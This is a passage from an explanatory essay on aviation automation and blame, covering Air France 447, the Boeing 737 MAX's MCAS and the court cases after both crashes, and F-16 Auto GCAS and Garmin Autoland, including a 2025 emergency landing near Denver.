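Thirteen safe flights are also weak evidence that the risk was low. If one crew in ten lost control after such a failure, 13 crews in a row would still keep control about a quarter of the time, so nobody had a good estimate of the crews' miss rate.

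### Experiments on surprise and manual skill

*The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Stephen Casner and two colleagues, 2013) describes a test of 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that airlines regularly rehearse, including a stall. The pilots responded correctly and in similar ways when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. They had learned what to do once they knew what was happening, but had little practice in recognising it.

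In a second study, published in 2014, Casner's group watched 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. This suggests more hours of hand-flying in calm conditions would not have prepared the crew of flight 447 very well.

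Less predictable training seems to help pilots handle surprises. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Annemarie Landman and colleagues had ten pilots practise handling control problems in a varied, unpredictable order and ten others practise the same responses in a predictable one. The pilots with unpredictable training took longer to identify the faults during practice, but understood and handled a surprise test better. Both groups were small, and because the test came soon after the training, the study does not show how long the benefit lasts.

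### Changes to training and equipment

In the summer of 2009, Air France added a simulator session on unreliable speeds, flight in alternate law at high altitude, and the approach to a stall. From March 2010, captains had to name their deputy, who would sit in the left seat and monitor. Airbus advised airlines to practise the procedure at high altitude.

Regulators moved more slowly. In 2013, mainly because of another 2009 crash, near Buffalo, the United States decided to require airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls. The requirement took effect in 2019. Since December 2019, trainee airline pilots in the EU have had to practise recovering from upsets in a real aeroplane.

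The equipment changed less. By 11 June 2009, Air France had replaced the type of Pitot probe used on flight 447 across its A330 and A340 fleets. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then banned that type on both models and allowed no more than one probe of the successor type on each aircraft. The BEA also wanted regulators to consider a display of angle of attack, a clear message when speeds become unreliable, a stall warning that keeps working at very low measured speeds, and flight director bars that do not contradict the stall warning. Reuters reported in *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* that the accident did not lead to major technical changes.

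Aircraft can also do more before handing control back to the crew. The Boeing 787 can calculate a substitute airspeed from its angle of attack and other data, so its crew has a usable speed when its airspeed probes fail.

### From acquittal to conviction

Investigating judges opened a formal manslaughter case against Airbus and Air France in 2011 and dropped it in 2019, largely blaming the crew. An appeal court overruled them in 2021 and sent both companies to trial.

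In April 2023 the trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), it found that they had made errors of "imprudence", but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash. French criminal law requires the causal link to be certain, not just probable. Better training might have saved the aircraft, but nobody could prove that it would have. Nor could anyone prove that newer probes would have, since EASA later restricted those too.

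The Paris appeal court reversed the acquittal on 21 May 2026, after an eight-week trial the previous autumn. It convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes the court's finding that they were "solely and entirely responsible". The fine equals a few minutes of either company's revenue, but the families said the companies' reputations were at stake.

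The second court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe", according to the aviation magazine Airways, and said the companies could have prevented it by dealing sooner with known risks, including icing of the probes and inadequate pilot training. If a company knows that a fault will recur and that crews are badly prepared for it, it can expect crews to make mistakes. On that reasoning, the pilots' errors do not break the causal link between the companies' failures and the deaths.

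The BEA, which does not assign blame, had documented much of what the companies knew:

- Between February 2005 and March 2009, Airbus learned of 16 incidents in cruise in which ice or water had probably blocked at least two probes. Nine of them happened in 2008, and Airbus could not explain the increase.
- In September 2007 Airbus recommended a newer probe, saying that it performed better in severe icing. A revised version of the advice in November 2008 left out the point about icing.
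- In December 2008 Airbus told airlines at a training conference that frozen probes could lead to a stall. That month it also told EASA that the recent incidents did not affect the fleet's airworthiness.
- An internal Air France review had found that some long-haul pilots had weak flying skills and poor awareness during system failures.
- Air France began replacing the probes in April 2009 and finished its first aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off.

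The companies can fairly say that the regulator also knew about the incidents. EASA reviewed them in March 2009 and decided not to make the new probes compulsory. After the crash, EASA's test pilots simulated the failure and again rated it "major". The probes on flight 447 also met standards stricter than the law required.

Both companies have denied the charges throughout, and at the trial they disagreed bitterly about the cause. Both said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which rules on the law and does not rehear the facts. Danièle Lamy, who heads the victims' association and lost her son, asked them to stop. Lawyers expect the appeal to take years, and Reuters reports that the families' lawyer, Alain Jakubowicz, could not rule out a third full trial.

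A Paris criminal court ruled similarly in another case on 28 September 2026, giving the Spanish airline Swiftair the same maximum fine for involuntary manslaughter, as allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) reports. Swiftair's aircraft, chartered by Air Algérie, had crashed in the Sahel in 2014 after ice blocked sensors on the engines and the crew failed to correct the loss of thrust.

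### Were the pilots a moral crumple zone?

Elish's main examples of a moral crumple zone include flight 447 and the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. She argued that public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, even though automation did most of the flying, had weakened the pilots' skills and still left them responsible for whatever it could not handle.

Much of the BEA's evidence supports her. The crew took over without being told what had failed, and could not see the angle of attack. The side-sticks made it hard for one pilot to see what the other was doing. The BEA considered that any crew would have been surprised, and that other crews might well have ignored the first short warnings.

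The main objection is that these pilots had a great deal of control. The engines and control surfaces responded correctly throughout, and the aircraft would have stayed close to its altitude if the pilot had not changed its pitch. The other 13 crews lost the same information and did not stall. The monitoring pilot saw the climb within half a minute and asked for a descent, so the crew knew at least part of the solution in time. A nurse who gets misleading information from an infusion pump has much less room to make a good decision than these pilots had.

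Elish's term fits the start of the emergency better than what followed. In the first 46 seconds, the pilots had physical control but little means of understanding the aircraft, and their training made their reactions likely. It is harder to attribute their holding the nose up through nearly a minute of stall warnings to the system, though poor training and the flight director partly explain it.

The blame did not stay with the pilots, who died in the crash, and the courts tried only the companies. The 2019 decision to drop the case came close to what Elish describes, while the 2026 judgment went to the other extreme and found the companies "solely and entirely responsible." That finding makes sense as a ruling on who should answer in court, but it poorly describes how the aircraft came to stall.

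## Boeing 737 MAX: a control function acts on one false reading

On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected when its speed readings became unreliable, but on the Boeing 737 MAX an automatic function kept pushing the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The design did not compare that sensor with the working one on the other side. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within minutes of takeoff. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

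The control function is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, reconstructs the first crash. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing and the FAA had judged the risk.

### Why Boeing added MCAS and how it worked

The MAX is a version of an airliner the FAA first approved in 1967, with larger engines in redesigned housings. Boeing's early tests showed that the new engines pushed the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing made small aerodynamic changes and added MCAS, which pushed the nose back down.

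MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots adjust, or *trim*, the stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant pressure on the control column. The cockpit scale runs from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17, in units of one degree. Pilots can trim with thumb switches that drive an electric motor, or with a hand-turned wheel. Two cutout switches remove power from the motor.

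MCAS followed these steps:

1. A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle of attack, but MCAS read only one vane on any given flight. The flight control computers took turns, so it used the left vane on one flight and the right on the next.
2. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down. One activation could move it by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed and 0.65 degrees at high speed.
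3. When the angle fell again, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. If the pilot trimmed the nose up, MCAS stopped and reset. If the angle still read high five seconds later, MCAS made another movement of up to the full amount.

Boeing assumed that a pilot who used the thumb switches would bring the aircraft fully back into trim. A pilot who reversed only part of the movement started the next activation in a worse position, so the 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation and not to the total.

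On a 737, pulling the column back normally stops the motor from trimming the nose down. MCAS was meant to trim the nose down while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing suspended this older protection whenever MCAS was active.

### The crew that recovered

On 28 October 2018, the day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta. Its newly replaced left vane, which a repair shop had miscalibrated, read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. At liftoff, the captain's *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started and stayed on for the rest of the flight. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings were also too low.

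The captain compared the displays, saw that his were wrong and gave control to the first officer, whose instruments worked. An off-duty pilot travelling with them pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The first officer found the column heavy, and the captain noticed that the stabiliser moved nose-down a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming each time. After three of these movements, he treated the problem as a *runaway stabiliser*, in which the motor runs without a command, and used the cutout switches to turn the motor off. He later switched it back on, and the problem returned almost at once. He cut it out again, and the crew trimmed by hand all the way to Jakarta.

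It helped this crew that the pilot with good instruments did the flying, which left the captain free to work out what was wrong, and that a third person was watching. They could respond without knowing that MCAS existed, but even their response, the best of the three crews, took more than two minutes. The column was already heavy before the captain declared an urgency at 14:25:46, and he cut out the motor at 14:28:08.

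Little of this reached the next crew. The captain's maintenance entry listed disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches. His electronic safety report mentioned the trim "running to the wrong direction", but the airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 08:30, two hours after the crash.

### Lion Air flight 610

On the next morning's flight, the captain kept flying with the faulty instruments while the first officer handled the radio and searched for a checklist. When the flaps came up, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, which happened to disable MCAS for almost two minutes. The crew then retracted the flaps without any recorded discussion, and MCAS started again.

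Over about the next five minutes, MCAS activated 21 times, and the crew trimmed back each time. The first officer was reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which did not address the stabiliser. The controller gave them several new headings. The captain then asked the first officer to take over, apparently without explaining that he had been trimming against something every few seconds.

| Seconds before the recording ended | MCAS | First officer | Stabiliser position |
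|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | Nose-down for 8 seconds | | 5.4 falls to 3.4 |
| 46 | | Trims up for 1 second | 3.5 |
| 39 | Nose-down for 3 seconds | Trims up for 1 second, pulling with 29 kg of force | 2.9 |
| 35 | | Trims up for 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 27 | Nose-down for 8 seconds | Pulls with 37 kg | 1.3 |
| 18 | | Trims up for 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 11 | Nose-down for 4 seconds | Pulls with 42 kg | 0.3 |
| 8 | | Trims up for 2 seconds; the aircraft is falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute | |
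| 1 | Nose-down again | | |

The captain had held the stabiliser at around 5 units with longer inputs, often lasting six seconds or more. The first officer's shorter inputs recovered very little. When the first officer said that the aircraft was flying down, the captain, who was talking to the controller, answered that it was OK.

Molloy (2019) reports in *Lion Air Flight 610* that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors and saw Boeing as the catalyst. They found that MCAS relied too heavily on a single sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

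### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Shortly after flight 302 lifted off, its left vane jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker started, and the left airspeed and altitude readings dropped. After the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain only partly reversed this, and five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again. He fully reversed the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim.

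By then pilots had written instructions, and this crew followed the most important one by moving the cutout switches. This stopped the motor that both MCAS and the thumb switches use, with the nose still trimmed down. The crew could now trim only with the hand wheel, and they reported that it did not work. At high speed, air pressure on the tail can make the wheel very hard to turn. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so someone had apparently switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived.

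Investigators still disagree about the crew's part. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian report, which gives repeated MCAS commands from a false reading as the probable cause. The NTSB thinks a bird most likely broke the vane and complains that the report left out its evidence. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the American investigators' view that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The BEA (2023) accepts the report's finding on MCAS but disputes its analysis of the crew's performance before MCAS activated. Both criticisms may be right, but a safe design should not need a crew to perform perfectly within seconds of take-off.

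### The assumption that pilots would stop it

In 2012, when the limit was still 0.6 degrees, Boeing's pilots tried a false activation of MCAS in a simulator, and Boeing classed the failure as "major". A "catastrophic" failure must be extremely improbable, about one in a billion, and no single fault may cause it. The requirements for a "major" failure are weaker, so MCAS could rely on a single sensor. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees to improve handling near a stall at low speed. It repeated some of the assessment and kept the "major" rating.

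The rating depended on how pilots would respond to unwanted trim. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise it and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill. It also assumed that they would act at once to remove the extra force on the column, and follow the runaway procedure if the trim continued. This was an accepted method, as FAA guidance told manufacturers to assume "immediate action".

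The simulator tests did not challenge those assumptions, because Boeing moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding MCAS a false angle of attack. The test pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, but had no stick shaker and no disagreeing airspeeds. The real crews had both before MCAS activated. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts together would affect pilots' responses. On the three flights, the crews responded differently from each other and from what Boeing had assumed.

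The pilots lacked an alert that might have helped them. Boeing meant every MAX to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed, but the software showed the warning only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. About one airline in five had bought it, and Lion Air had not. Boeing noticed the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020. The checklist for the warning listed no actions, so the warning could have helped only by showing pilots that a vane was the source of the other alerts.

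In the expected-value test, Boeing had in effect set the pilots' miss rate close to zero without measuring it under realistic conditions. In a joint study in 2002, the FAA and industry had pointed out that nobody had a satisfactory way to estimate such errors. The NTSB's seven recommendations included re-examining the same assumption on other airliners, developing validated tools to test it, and installing systems that show crews which action matters most when many alerts sound.

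### Leaving MCAS out of the manuals

Boeing sold the MAX as an update that needed little extra pilot training, and the pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. According to Flying, Boeing expected pilots to see an MCAS malfunction as an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which they already knew how to handle.

A typical stabiliser runaway continues until somebody stops it, but MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts, paused whenever the pilot trimmed and then started again. Pulling the column back no longer stopped the trim motor. Pilots were also used to seeing the trim wheel turn by itself, because another automatic function, Speed Trim, often moves the stabiliser during the climb. The captain who recovered blamed Speed Trim in his report.

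Knowing about MCAS would probably have shortened the diagnosis and might have led the Lion Air crew to leave the flaps out. But information alone did not prevent the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The airline had received Boeing's information four months earlier, as the NTSB points out, and regulators had required only written instructions, not formal training.

### The redesign

Boeing says the redesigned MCAS works only if both vanes agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the column. The FAA (2021) had identified the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands after a reset as separate safety issues.

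A miss here means that MCAS fails to act when the angle of attack is too high, and a false action means that it pushes the nose down when the angle is normal.

| Change | Effect on false actions | Effect on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both vanes must agree | Much rarer | More common, because one broken vane disables MCAS |
| One activation | As common, but they cannot build up | MCAS may not help again if the angle stays high |
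| Limited movement | As common, but much less harmful | MCAS may correct a real high angle less strongly |

As with paired fire detectors, requiring both vanes to agree helps less if they fail together, for instance because of ice or a repeated maintenance mistake. The extra misses caused by requiring agreement do little harm, because they matter only if a pilot is also flying by hand close to a stall.

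The limit on how far MCAS can move the stabilizer matters most when the comparison of the two vanes fails. Pilots who never work out what is happening can still hold the nose up by pulling on the control column, so safety no longer depends on a diagnosis within seconds. Two vanes cannot show which of them is wrong, so the new MCAS has to switch off when they disagree. The pilots lose very little when that happens, unlike the crew of flight 447.

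### Who answered for it

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. The same day, it filed a *deferred prosecution agreement*, in which Boeing admitted responsibility and the department agreed to drop the charge if the company met certain conditions. The charge concerned what Boeing had told the FAA, so no criminal court had to decide whether the design itself was criminally negligent.

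Prosecutors tried only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX. They accused him of hiding from the FAA that MCAS now worked at lower speeds, which led the agency to leave it out of its training requirements. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury in Fort Worth acquitted him of wire fraud in March 2022. Forkner had some control over what the FAA knew, but he had not chosen to make MCAS rely on a single sensor or to let it move the stabilizer further. A conviction would have come close to making him a moral crumple zone for decisions made by many engineers and managers.

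According to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the department found in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024. In May 2025, after the change of government, the department signed a non-prosecution agreement, which required no guilty plea. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists the terms as a fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for safety and compliance.

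O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He said that the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but that he had no authority to block it for that reason. Some families appealed, while Boeing's lawyer told the appeal court that more than 60 others supported the deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit rejected the appeal in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), holding that the law on victims' rights did not let it review the merits of a dismissal. The court refused a rehearing in May, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Payments from the fund were then set to begin, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*.

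The Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes. That explanation gives more weight to the pilots' knowledge than to the false reading and MCAS's repeated commands, although the Ethiopian crew had been told about MCAS.

Civil juries have since decided how much Boeing owes the families of some victims of the Ethiopian Airlines crash. *Decizie istorică în instanță*, a Romanian news report, lists awards of $28.45 million in November 2025, $49.5 million in May 2026 and later $29 million. In the May trial, Boeing's lawyers accepted that the family deserved substantial compensation and disputed only the amount.

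### Less automation, or no hidden single-sensor authority?

Some people conclude from the MAX that airliners need less automation. Neither aircraft would have crashed in this way without MCAS, and the one crew that survived the fault did so by switching off the motor. MCAS dealt with a rare situation, so even a small rate of false actions could outweigh its benefit. A purely aerodynamic solution could not have acted on a false reading, if one had been practical.

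However, the evidence gives little support to "less automation" as a general rule. The column switch that Boeing suspended was an automatic protection that would have stopped the motor when the pilots pulled back. The missing disagreement warning was also automatic. To address the confusion in the cockpit, the NTSB proposed a system that helps pilots diagnose a failure, which adds automation to diagnosis but not to action.

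The rule against hidden, single-sensor authority explains more, but some parts of it matter more than others. Telling pilots about MCAS did not prevent the crash of flight 302. Comparing the two vanes would have prevented the false activations on all three flights, since their readings differed by at least 20 degrees each time. Limiting how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in total would probably have let both lost crews keep flying even with the false reading. Disclosure matters most for the failures that these two protections miss, because pilots still have to recognise those themselves.

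## Ground avoidance and emergency landing: the machine takes over from the pilot

On the 737 MAX, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots were awake and trying to hold it up. Two other systems take control on the assumption that the pilot has stopped flying the aircraft. One pulls fighter jets out of dives just before they would hit the ground. The other, on private and business aircraft, chooses an airport and lands there if the pilot collapses. Neither measures whether the pilot is conscious, so both depend on indirect signs, mainly a lack of input from the pilot.

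### How an F-16 avoids the ground

Fighter pilots often die by flying a working aircraft into the ground. A hard turn can drain the blood from a pilot's head and cause a blackout. Other pilots lose track of which way is up or concentrate too hard on a target. Investigators call such crashes *controlled flight into terrain*. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) counts 34 of them among US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. They cause about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine.

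In September 2014 the Air Force began fitting its newer F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which works as follows:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights.
2. In flight, the computer finds the aircraft's position on the map and draws a profile of the highest ground ahead.
3. It constantly recalculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment.
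4. When that path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot gets control back.

A jet can therefore dive straight at a hill without setting off the system, as long as it could still pull out in time. The height it needs depends heavily on the dive. If we treat the pull-up as part of a circle, the height lost is roughly:

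h = v² / (g(n − 1)) × (1 − cos θ)

Here v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, n is the pull in g and θ is the dive angle. At 450 knots and 5 g, a jet in a 45-degree dive loses about 1,300 feet before it levels out, and one in a 10-degree dive loses about 70. An alarm set at 1,300 feet would sound throughout an ordinary low-level flight, and one set at 100 feet would sound too late in a steep dive. The real calculation must also allow for the roll and for map errors.

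### Why earlier warnings did not lower the accident rate

Before Auto GCAS, engineers had put six different warning systems on the F-16. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. Pilots who were awake often found the warnings came too early and ignored them or switched them off, much as the Deepwater Horizon crew inhibited the rig's gas alarms.

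Better timing could not have solved both problems. To find out what pilots would tolerate, the developers had them fly many kinds of dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. They did not like to pull up with less than about 1.5 seconds left. Air Force Magazine describes this as time to impact, but it makes more sense as time to the last possible recovery, because a jet in the 45-degree dive above would be only about 800 feet up 1.5 seconds before impact, too low to recover.

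*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) calls the interval between the point where pilots stop regarding a takeover as a nuisance and the point where a full-strength recovery would only just clear the ground the *nuisance budget*. A warning before this interval annoys pilots who were about to pull up anyway, while a warning within it leaves a pilot hardly any time to notice, understand and react. A computer reacts almost instantly, so Auto GCAS can wait until only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remain.

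Just before the last moment for recovery, nearly every alert pilot has already pulled up. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pilot has blacked out in one dive in 10,000, and that a fifth of alert pilots are still diving three seconds before the last moment, but only one in 10,000 half a second before it. An alarm at three seconds would be needless about 2,000 times for every real emergency, and a takeover at half a second only about once. Waiting therefore cuts the rate of false actions in the expected-value test from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent. It hardly raises the miss rate if the map and the predicted path are accurate. That accuracy matters because a late recovery leaves little margin for error.

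The developers ranked their design rules. The system must first do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, then not interfere with the mission, and only then prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, which would leave them without its protection.

### What test pilots trusted

A pilot can stop an automatic recovery at any time. Two chevrons on the display in front of the pilot move together as a takeover approaches, and a warning sounds just before it. The pilot can also help by pulling harder than 5 g. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g and recovered roughly 1,300 feet higher than the automatic manoeuvre would have. Disoriented pilots who realise they are in trouble can start the same kind of recovery themselves with a separate control.

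Lyons and colleagues studied trust in the system among 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots answered an online survey and then gave interviews of 20 to 60 minutes, which the researchers analysed for common themes. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also mentioned its reliability in tests, the chevrons, and a manoeuvre that matched their own training.

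These results fit the order of the design rules, but the study reports no trust scores and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much each factor mattered. Test pilots are also unusual users, since testers in one 2010 project carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, whereas most squadron pilots must take other people's word that the system works.

Lyons and colleagues also worried about overtrust. Pilots who believe that Auto GCAS will always save them may fly more aggressively, or use the chevrons to judge how low they can go. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of crashes of the kinds that had happened in the past, assuming that pilots would keep flying as before. If the system achieves 98 per cent, pilots would have to get into such trouble 50 times as often to bring deaths back to the old level. Somewhat bolder flying would therefore reduce the benefit but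 would be very unlikely to cancel it.

### Aircraft saved and aircraft lost

*Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. In 2012 the Air Force expected it to save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining service life, so it has already saved more people than forecast. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports three F-22s saved as well, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. The F-22 uses the same automatic pull-up but triggers it at a preset altitude instead of scanning the terrain.

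It is usually hard to prove that a safety system saved somebody, because nobody can repeat the flight without it. These counts are more convincing than most because the system takes over so late. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who blacked out over Nevada in 2020. The system took over at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped. They might have woken without it, but they would have had less than a second to act.

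The system does not prevent every kind of crash:

- **Mid-air collisions.** These cause about 24 per cent of F-16 losses, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, AFRL. It developed a combined system that avoids both the ground and other aircraft and tested it successfully in 2017, but said afterwards that no suitable encrypted data link existed to put it into service.
- **Failures of the aircraft.** Cohen (2024), in *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*, reports the loss of an F-16C that had partially lost power. Auto GCAS is for working aircraft that are about to hit the ground.
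- **Older jets.** Early F-16s have analogue flight control computers, which cannot run the software without new hardware.

The delay for older jets has mattered most in Taiwan. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a Taiwanese F-16V pilot blacked out and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before his wingman's radio calls woke him. Another F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026. A former F-16 instructor warned against blaming that crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, which depends on the mission computer and would not have worked if that had failed. Taiwan asked the US Air Force to hurry, but in October 2026 the two countries were still testing software the US had released in July, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

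The F-35 has carried Auto GCAS since 2019. The US Navy is about to start fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### How Garmin's Autoland works

In October 1999 a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure. Its pilots stopped answering the radio, and the plane flew on for nearly four hours before crashing in South Dakota, killing all six people aboard. The aviation news service The Air Current reports that the crash inspired the avionics company Garmin to develop Emergency Autoland. Regulators first certified the system in 2020. More than 2,500 aircraft now have it, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*.

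A passenger or pilot can start Autoland by pressing a button. It can also start automatically if the pilot does not touch the controls for a long time, or if the aircraft spends a long time in a mode that holds its wings level. If cabin pressure is low, Emergency Descent Mode can first bring the aircraft down to thicker air, and Autoland follows if the pilot still does not respond.

*Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), describes what happens next. Somebody can cancel during a delay of up to ten seconds after a button press, or two minutes after an automatic start. Autoland then sets the transponder to 7700, the general emergency code. Unless there is high ground nearby, it flies straight and level for 25 seconds while it compares airports within 200 nautical miles by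 weather, terrain, fuel and runway. A synthetic voice broadcasts the aircraft's position, the chosen runway and the minutes to landing. On the way, Autoland can follow collision-avoidance advisories, as some airliners' autopilots do. It lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. A pilot can switch it off at any time with the autopilot disconnect button.

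The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice to controllers, warns that calls to the aircraft may go unanswered and that Autoland takes no account of closed runways or equipment on them. Autoland also cannot break off a landing and go round for another attempt.

The FAA accepted a lower standard of reliability for Garmin's Autoland than it requires of automatic landing systems on airliners, because Garmin assumed in its safety case that the pilot could not fly. Suppose, with invented figures, that in an emergency Autoland crashes once in 100 flights, a healthy pilot crashes once in 1,000, and nine out of ten flights crash with only untrained passengers to fly. Using Autoland then makes a crash 90 times less likely if the pilot is unconscious, but ten times more likely if the pilot is healthy.

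Passengers sometimes land an aircraft safely without such a system. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports that a passenger landed a King Air C90A safely in 2024 after the pilot had a cardiac arrest.

Autoland can also activate when it isn't needed. In September 2024 an unidentified object hit a Cirrus jet that was approaching Austin, Texas. The system activated twice, for ten seconds each time, and the pilot then landed normally. IFATCA uses the case to warn about unintended activations, but the case also suggests that a pilot can take back control.

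### The landing near Denver

On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200 took off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. It was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin rapidly lost pressure. Both pilots put on oxygen masks. Emergency Descent Mode and then Autoland engaged automatically, and Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

A recording of the tower frequency captured Autoland's synthetic voice announcing "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*. A pilot who had just left that airport heard the same message on the emergency frequency. He then heard a man, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, say they had lost cabin pressure. The King Air's crew could transmit only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled Autoland. The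 tower controller, treating the aircraft as one without a working radio, cleared it to land on any runway "if you can hear me".

The aircraft landed safely at about 2:20 p.m. According to AOPA, the private pilots' association, nobody needed treatment, and the airport expected to stay closed for at least 30 to 60 minutes. This was the first time Autoland had flown a real emergency from start to finish.

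The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said afterwards that the pilots had been conscious throughout and had chosen to leave the system on, ready to take over if anything went wrong. They were in cloud and icing over mountains and did not know why the cabin pressure had failed. The operator also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the Garmin systems, meaning that the crew could not keep some automatic functions and turn off the rest.

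This seems a defensible choice. A crew wearing masks after a sudden loss of pressure has a lot to do, and if the oxygen supply had also failed, Autoland would already have been flying them to a runway. But a reader commenting on Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* made a reasonable objection. According to this reader, Autoland held the aircraft at 18,000 feet for ten minutes while it crossed the mountains, although there was lower ground to the west. An alert crew could have turned west and descended sooner. The reader also doubted that the pilots were as ready to take over as the operator said.

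### Who was in command?

Under US aviation law, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, has final authority over it, and may break any rule as far as an emergency requires. The crew needed that exception because the flight manual restricts Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation.

AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reported that the FAA and NTSB were investigating the event. Neither appears to have published a conclusion. The FAA told The Air Current that it accepts the use of emergency systems to avert serious incidents if the equipment works as intended and complies with the regulations. This statement suggests that the FAA did not object to the crew's decision, but it is not a ruling on who was in charge.

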